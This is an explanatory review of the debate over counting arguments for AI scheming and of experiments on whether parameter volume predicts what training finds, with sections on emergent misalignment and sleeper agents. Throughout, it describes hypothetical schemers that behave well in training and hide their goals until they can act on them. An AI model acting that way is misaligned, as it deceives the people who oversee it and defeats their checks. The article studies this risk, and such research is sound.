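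Carlsmith replied by extending his example about Bob's dinner. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob went golfing last week because he likes golf more than films. Carlsmith thinks this should hardly change our guess about where Bob ate, and that learning that SGD avoids overfitting likewise need not change our view much on whether it avoids schemers.

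If Bob had a long record of unpopular choices, that would be a good reason to trust the counts less, and networks have likewise generalized on many tasks. But to conclude that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants, we would need to know about his taste in food. Carlsmith therefore asks for a property that explains why networks generalize and that schemers lack. Similar behaviour in training and testing does not rule out schemers, because a schemer can pursue the same goal in both. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers may have it too.

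Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument. In their parody, overfitting should be simpler than generalizing, because a network that overfits could output a constant everywhere outside the training set. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a different function does not seem simple. His answer is persuasive, so this parody is weaker than the one about counting.

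Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning would not be economically useful unless it generalized the way humans want. Another participant replied that engineers choose architectures by measures such as test error, and that a scheming model could still score well. Belrose was not sure that it could. The earlier experiments support part of the reply. Zhang and colleagues' plain network fitted the same images as Inception but generalized much worse. Engineers can see that difference and discard the plain network, but they would see no such difference with a successful schemer.

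### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger mainly objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, when a sound argument would count the programs or parameter settings that produce them. If a coin toss decides each bit of a program, a program whose essential instructions take *n* bits has a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, whatever bits follow. When a straight line fits the data, a program for the line needs far fewer essential bits than one that memorizes every point. Programs that generalize therefore get most of the probability, so this kind of counting correctly predicts that overfitting is rare.

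He thinks it can also favour schemers. Suppose an honest model needs *a* bits to specify its objective. A schemer needs *l* bits to make it care about some long-term outcome and another *b* bits to specify which one. If every setting of those *b* bits produces a schemer, schemers as a class have a probability of 2<sup>−*l*</sup>, compared with 2<sup>−*a*</sup> for the honest model. The world model and search procedure are the same for both, so they cancel out.

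Suppose the honest goal takes 20 bits to specify, and a scheming goal takes 10 fixed bits and 15 free ones. Each particular scheming goal then has a probability of 2<sup>−25</sup>, which makes it 32 times less likely than the honest goal. But the 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, scheming goals together have a probability of 2<sup>−10</sup>, so a schemer of some kind is 1,024 times as likely as the honest model.

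Two objections from the debate would change this. Carlsmith suggested that scheming may need machinery of its own. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many different non-scheming goals might also earn high reward, including goals that closely track the reward without being exactly what the designers wanted. Either change can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Probability of non-schemers | Probability of schemers | More likely class |
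|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−10</sup> | Schemers, by 1,024 to 1 |
| Scheming needs 12 more bits of machinery | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−22</sup> | Non-schemers, by 4 to 1 |
| 2<sup>11</sup> different 20-bit non-scheming goals work | 2<sup>−9</sup> | 2<sup>−10</sup> | Non-schemers, by 2 to 1 |

Hubinger accepted Greenblatt's point and said that he had chosen the simplest model to show that the reasoning was consistent. It is consistent, but the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a neural network. These include the lengths of the two kinds of objective, the length of any extra machinery, and the number of non-scheming goals that would work. Researchers also don't know whether networks have separable objectives, whether nearly every long-term goal would lead to high reward, or whether each additional bit halves the probability.

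### Parameter settings and the initial distribution

Belrose objected that coin-toss programs have little to do with deep learning. Such programs can be any length and run for any amount of time, while training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed. Hubinger answered that his criticism did not depend on the coin-toss model. He said that he would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but that researchers did not understand parameter space well enough to do it effectively.

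Turner agreed with Hubinger that counting functions is a mistake, because many parameter settings can give the same function, as in the small network with 27 settings. He thought Belrose and Pope had explained this better in an earlier draft. He also asked how Hubinger could make a counting argument over parameter settings while admitting that nobody knew how to do the count.

Belrose rejects indifference reasoning in general, so she did not accept that counting functions was the only error. In her view, the correct calculation weights each parameter setting by its probability at initialization. She would not call this counting, because it does not assume that unknown outcomes are equally likely. She suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, although it would be hard to connect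 such a low-level description to deception.

Part of the disagreement was therefore about what "counting" means. Both sides accepted the initial distribution over parameters as a sensible starting point, but neither could say what share of it corresponds to schemers. Turner is right that the argument for scheming lacks its main number without that share. Belrose and Pope also made their estimate of 0.1% without knowing it.

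### Attempts to repair the argument

Greenblatt thinks a version of the argument works for a network with a "goal slot", a component whose contents can change while the rest of the network pursues whatever goal is there. In his sketch, the network predicts the consequences of many possible actions. The slot holds a set of weights that combine these predictions into a score for each action, and the network takes the action with the highest score. Training picks at random among the sets of weights that lead to high reward.

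Weights that track the reward almost perfectly would do well in training. So would weights that mostly track long-term outcomes, because a network with them would seek reward to keep training from changing its goal. Greenblatt argues that a capable network has to make many long-range predictions but needs to represent something close to the reward only once, so a random combination of these is more likely to reflect long-term outcomes.

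He says it is unclear whether the relative number of such predictions determines which goals training selects. His sketch also assumes that a model can score well enough only by reasoning about its training, and that its predictions take its own goal into account. Still, the central claim is easier to test than a count of imaginary goals, because researchers could in principle measure how much of a network's internal activity represents long-term outcomes.

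Belrose and Pope reject the idea that networks have a goal slot. They argue that a separate, general-purpose system for pursuing any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its current task. They expect networks to learn collections of habits that people may later describe as goals. Carlsmith replies that people do represent goals explicitly, such as getting to New York, and that these goals help explain what they do. But he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in the looser sense that their habits can be described that way.

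John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, said that the essay had refuted a common but mediocre version of the argument. In the version he defends, networks develop general-purpose search for the same reason that they generalize. One method that solves many problems can be more compact than a separate solution for each, so a bias towards compact solutions should favour it. He conceded that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to formalize this, and he doubted that internal search saves space in current architectures. Even if it does, search is only a way of pursuing goals, and it would take a further argument to show that those goals lead to scheming.

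### Later arguments about simplicity and measure

The dispute continued online into 2026, partly over whether counting and simplicity are different arguments. They can describe the same thing, because an instruction that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness and also allows many different goals. The free bits in Hubinger's model work the same way. But the total probability of scheming still depends on how probable each possibility is, so having many possible goals does not by itself make scheming likely.

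Experiments with the video game CoinRun are a useful test of the broader claim that training rarely produces the intended goal because so many other goals would fit the training data. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, the AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Langosco and others found that putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted this mix of levels, but the AI learned the intended one.

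The CoinRun result is good evidence that a little varied data can rule out many unintended goals. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the CoinRun AI could not reason about its training. A schemer that wanted to go right could collect the coin in every training level and wait for a chance to do what it wanted, so more varied levels would not distinguish it from an honest model. CoinRun does not show whether training would produce such a schemer.

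Counting arguments also face an older problem, which is choosing what to count. Belrose and Pope mention Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer depends on how one picks the chord, which the word "random" does not specify. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

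The same problem applies to goals, which can be listed and assigned probabilities in many ways. One reply is that goals humans would like make up a tiny share of possible goals under nearly any measure that doesn't favor them in advance. That may be true, but selection can make a rare outcome common. Evolution has produced a great many animals with legs, even though only a tiny share of possible genomes would produce one.

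## Tests since 2022 of whether volume decides what training finds

Both sides of the dispute accepted the initial distribution over parameters as a starting point, but it predicts the result of training only if SGD reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. According to the volume hypothesis, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that generalize badly, and SGD finds them mainly for this reason. If this is right, we could learn a lot about how often training produces schemers from how much volume they occupy, but we would learn much less if SGD is strongly biased toward some solutions for reasons other than volume.

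### Guess and check

The simplest test of the hypothesis replaces SGD with "guess and check", which draws parameters at random until the network labels every training example correctly. The networks it finds are an unbiased sample of the parameter volume that fits the data. If they do as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD, SGD's own bias cannot be adding much to generalization. Unlike the earlier comparison by Mingard and colleagues, this test does not have to treat networks as infinitely wide.

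Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested guess and check and other methods that use no gradients. On very small training sets, the only ones for which guess and check is feasible, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the task of telling handwritten 0s from 7s. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the 16 training examples. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With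 a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed.

The scale of the weights affects SGD but not guess and check. Doubling all the weights in one layer of their ReLU network doubles the outputs but doesn't change which is larger, so the predicted labels stay the same, and guess and check depends only on those labels. SGD minimizes the loss, which also depends on the size of the outputs. If the weights start out large, the loss is close to zero as soon as the labels are right, so SGD almost stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some training images. If the weights start out smaller, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those images.

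Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 training images, but further training nearly always raised their test accuracy. So in this setting, SGD was doing more than sampling the available volume.

The setting is tiny, though, and guess and check cannot handle many more images. Random guessing gets *n* binary labels right with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. That is about one in 65,000 for 16 images and about one in four billion for 32, the most Peleg and Hein used.

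They also found that widening the networks helped SGD but made little difference to guess and check, while adding layers made guess and check worse. By contrast, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, a simplified model in which the network is a product of matrices, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth. The split of volume between good and bad solutions evidently varies between architectures, so it is risky to generalize from any one of them.

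### Estimating the volume at each test accuracy

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the volume of parameter space at each combination of training loss and test performance on four tasks. It used methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy, even when some states are far too rare to find by random sampling. At low training loss, the states with the most volume generally did better on new data than the networks SGD found. This supports the volume hypothesis, but the advantage was smaller in wider networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

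Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflict with Peleg and Hein came from the amount of training data, and tested intermediate amounts. Every weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so measuring volume amounts to counting settings. Their base model has 75,958 parameters and therefore 2<sup>75,958</sup> settings. They grouped these by *A*, the number of training images the network gets right, and *Q*, the number of test images it gets right, and estimated the size *g*(*A*, *Q*) of each group. The method, Wang-Landau sampling, starts by assuming that all groups are the same size and corrects this during a random walk:

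1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and find *A*′ and *Q*′ for the new network.
2. Move to the new network with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

   and otherwise stay put.

3. Multiply the estimate for the current group by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718.
4. When the walk has visited all the groups about equally often, replace *f* with its square root and carry on, until *f* is almost 1.

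Suppose one group contains a thousand times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about a thousand times as long in the larger group. But if the estimates also differ by a factor of a thousand, the walk accepts only one in a thousand proposed moves from the smaller group to the larger one, so it visits both about equally. Equal visits are therefore a sign that the estimates have the right ratios.

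To keep this manageable, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and a ten-point range of test accuracy. They also split the range among several walkers. The longest run still took 645 hours. Among networks with no training errors, volume fell so steeply on either side of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near the peak. They therefore took the accuracy at the peak as the score for random sampling, and compared it with gradient descent on all the training images at once and with SGD on small batches. These are the test accuracies for the base model on MNIST:

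| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's advantage fell from 30.2 points to 13.5, and SGD's fell from 27.4 to 6.7. Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

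The other networks mostly followed the same trend, with exceptions between 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent's lead grew from 8.3 points to 12.6 with a deeper network on MNIST. SGD's lead also grew slightly for that network, and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Accuracy varied by several points between training runs, so these increases may be noise.

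Whether the gap narrows also depends on how it is measured. The absolute gap in accuracy was bound to narrow as both methods approached 100%. But in the base model on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with small-batch SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4.

The amount of data also doesn't fully explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues, who found an advantage for high-volume states with training sets as small as 40 points on a spiral and 250 MNIST images. With 300 MNIST images, random sampling in the binary networks still trailed by 6.5 to 16.6 points. Part of the difference may come from the restriction to binary weights, which Pakman and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They also had no evidence from larger networks, and their largest training set was 1% of MNIST, so extending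 the trend to language models would be a guess.

### The volume around a single trained network

A different approach starts from a trained network and asks how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the size of this region its local volume. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the essay that compared the counting argument to a prediction of overfitting.) From the trained parameters, they pick a random direction **u** and search for the distance *r*(**u**) at which the network's outputs differ from the original by more than a small threshold. With *n* parameters, the volume is

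$$V=V_{\text{ball}}\times\text{average of } r(\mathbf{u})^n,$$

where *V*<sub>ball</sub> is the volume of an *n*-dimensional ball of radius 1.

The power *n* makes this average extremely hard to estimate. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes more than 10<sup>14,000</sup> times as much. A sample of a few thousand directions will almost certainly miss those that contribute most, so the estimate will be far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often along directions where the loss is flat, using information that the Adam optimizer already collects. They also weight the region by the distribution of initial parameters, because some directions never change the network's behaviour and would otherwise make the volume infinite.

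For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw of initial parameters has a 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup> chance of landing in this region. They do not know how close this is to the true value. Comparisons between networks are more informative if the estimates have similar errors. They trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate "poison" set. The poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller local volume.

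They regard these results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, though not with every version of it. They think the strong version, in which training samples from the Bayesian posterior and a solution's chances depend only on its prior probability and its loss, is probably false for real networks. Within a single valley of the loss, gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which distorts the distribution. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending up in a valley is proportional to its total volume. Their experiments do not test this directly, because that would require knowing how often training reaches each valley.

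Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found solutions that generalize well but occupy little volume. One of their networks scored 67.5% on the MNIST test images after training on 60 examples and 97.7% after training on all 60,000. The parameters from the full training set also fit the 60 examples, so they were an available solution in the small run. But the loss on those 60 examples stayed low in a much smaller region around these parameters than around the solution the small run found.

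This is good evidence both that SGD tends to find large regions and that the largest region need not contain the best solution. On this account, more data helps because it shrinks the regions around mediocre solutions faster than those around good ones. Adding mislabelled images to the training set produced solutions with smaller volumes than adding the same number of correctly labelled images, so a small volume doesn't show that a solution is good either.

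On two other tasks, a spiral classification problem and modular arithmetic, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small solutions that together they have more total volume. This would reconcile the results with the volume hypothesis, but they did not count the solutions, so the explanation is untested. The same problem would arise with schemers, because we could not work out how many there are by measuring the volume around one.

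Results on modular arithmetic also appear to conflict over "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early and generalizes only much later. Fan and colleagues found that local volume shrank steadily during grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up to the work by Yang and colleagues, reports an especially strong advantage for high-volume states. Both results can be right, because Yang's method adds up all the parameter settings with a given test accuracy, while local volume covers only the surroundings of one network.

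### Models that agree on every test input

The method of Pakman and colleagues, like the earlier comparison by Mingard and colleagues, cannot distinguish a schemer from an honest model with the same scores. Both models would fall into the same group, and the group's size would not show what proportion of it is schemers. Finding that proportion would require a third measurement, such as what each network does when it has a real opportunity to gain power.

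Pakman and colleagues explain why volume can produce generalization. If random parameters give the target function with probability *p*, guess and check needs at most about 1/*p* draws on average, so it tries only about 1/*p* rival functions that might fit the data by luck. The number of examples needed to rule them out grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. But more examples rule out only rivals that make mistakes on inputs like those in training, so no number of them would rule out a schemer that behaves perfectly on all such inputs.

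Local volume is more promising here because it can differ between networks that give the same answers. Scherlis and Belrose could tell the poisoned network from the normal one even using clean training images on which the two behaved indistinguishably. They hope that similar methods will eventually detect scheming.

Volume measurements might miss a schemer for two reasons. The poisoned network had to get a particular set of images wrong, which probably takes a lot of information, whereas a schemer might need only a short description of its goal. The method also counts every nearby network that behaves the same way on the measurement inputs, including those in which some hidden behaviour no longer works, so a mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate would hardly reduce the volume. Scheming might still reduce it noticeably if the model has to reason about its training to produce its ordinary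 answers.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a more precise measure of simplicity. Let *V*(*c*) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within *c* of its minimum. For small *c*, this volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(c)\propto c^{\lambda},$$

where λ is the local learning coefficient. A solution with a lower λ keeps more volume as the tolerance becomes stricter, and in this sense it is simpler. With *n* training examples and average loss *L*, its weight in the Bayesian posterior is roughly proportional to *e*<sup>−*nL*</sup>*n*<sup>−λ</sup>.

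Suppose an unintended solution has a λ lower by 10 but an average loss higher by 0.0001. With a million examples, the unintended solution is favoured by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>. With two million, the intended one is favoured by a factor of about 10<sup>24</sup>. Enough data outweighs simplicity if the simple solution makes even rare mistakes in training. But if a schemer has exactly the same loss as an honest model, the loss terms cancel and only λ matters. More data of the same kind would then increase the advantage of whichever model has the lower λ.

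This makes the disagreement between Hubinger and Carlsmith about simplicity more precise but doesn't resolve it. To settle it, one would need the values of λ for both kinds of model, and estimates of λ for large networks are approximate. The formula also describes Bayesian learning, and Scherlis and Belrose doubt that Bayesian learning accurately describes real training.

### Starting from a pretrained model

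Nearly all these experiments start from random parameters. Yang and colleagues include one with a pretrained image encoder, but they keep the encoder fixed and sample only the layers on top. An AI company usually trains a language model on a large body of text, then trains it further to be helpful or to complete tasks. If goals form mainly in this second stage, the relevant starting point is a model that already has concepts of honesty, deception and AI training. A solution that occupies a tiny share of the original parameter space could then be only a small change away from that model.

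Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to this situation. The term refers to the finding that a language model trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, may also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict this. The medical training data fit both a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about medicine, and a general one, being harmful everywhere.

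Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Models can learn the narrow solution, but the researchers had to push them towards it. In an earlier post on this work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they did so by penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. Roughly, it achieved a low training loss with a smaller change to the model, and it held up better when they disturbed that change.

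The preference seems hard to remove by adjusting the training procedure. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and one kind of data, improved the model's broader behaviour without raising the training loss. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes similar effects with harmless data. In one case, training on a small set of archaic bird names made a model answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

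These results give some support to critics of the counting argument. Training disfavoured the narrow solution, which has to behave one way on medical questions and another way elsewhere. If the same bias applies to training on good behaviour, it should favour a model that is good in general over one that is good only in training.

But scheming need not be a narrow solution in this sense. A commenter on the earlier post pointed out that some personalities are themselves conditional. "Be a training gamer" is a single trait that produces different behaviour in different situations without a separate rule for each. A bias towards general traits could then favour either kind of model. The bias also has exceptions. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* finds that consistent patterns in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt, can lead models to learn a behaviour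 only for inputs with that pattern.

A generally misaligned model also differs from a schemer in how easily researchers can detect it. Its answers to unrelated questions show which solution it has learned, whereas a schemer would try to answer such questions as an honest model would.

In a more direct test, researchers would start with a model whose behaviour on some prompts is known. They would then train it on different prompts, in a way compatible with either keeping or changing that behaviour, and see which happens. *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses experiments of this kind. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments also have this design, but they are better evidence about whether training would remove a schemer than about whether it would produce one.
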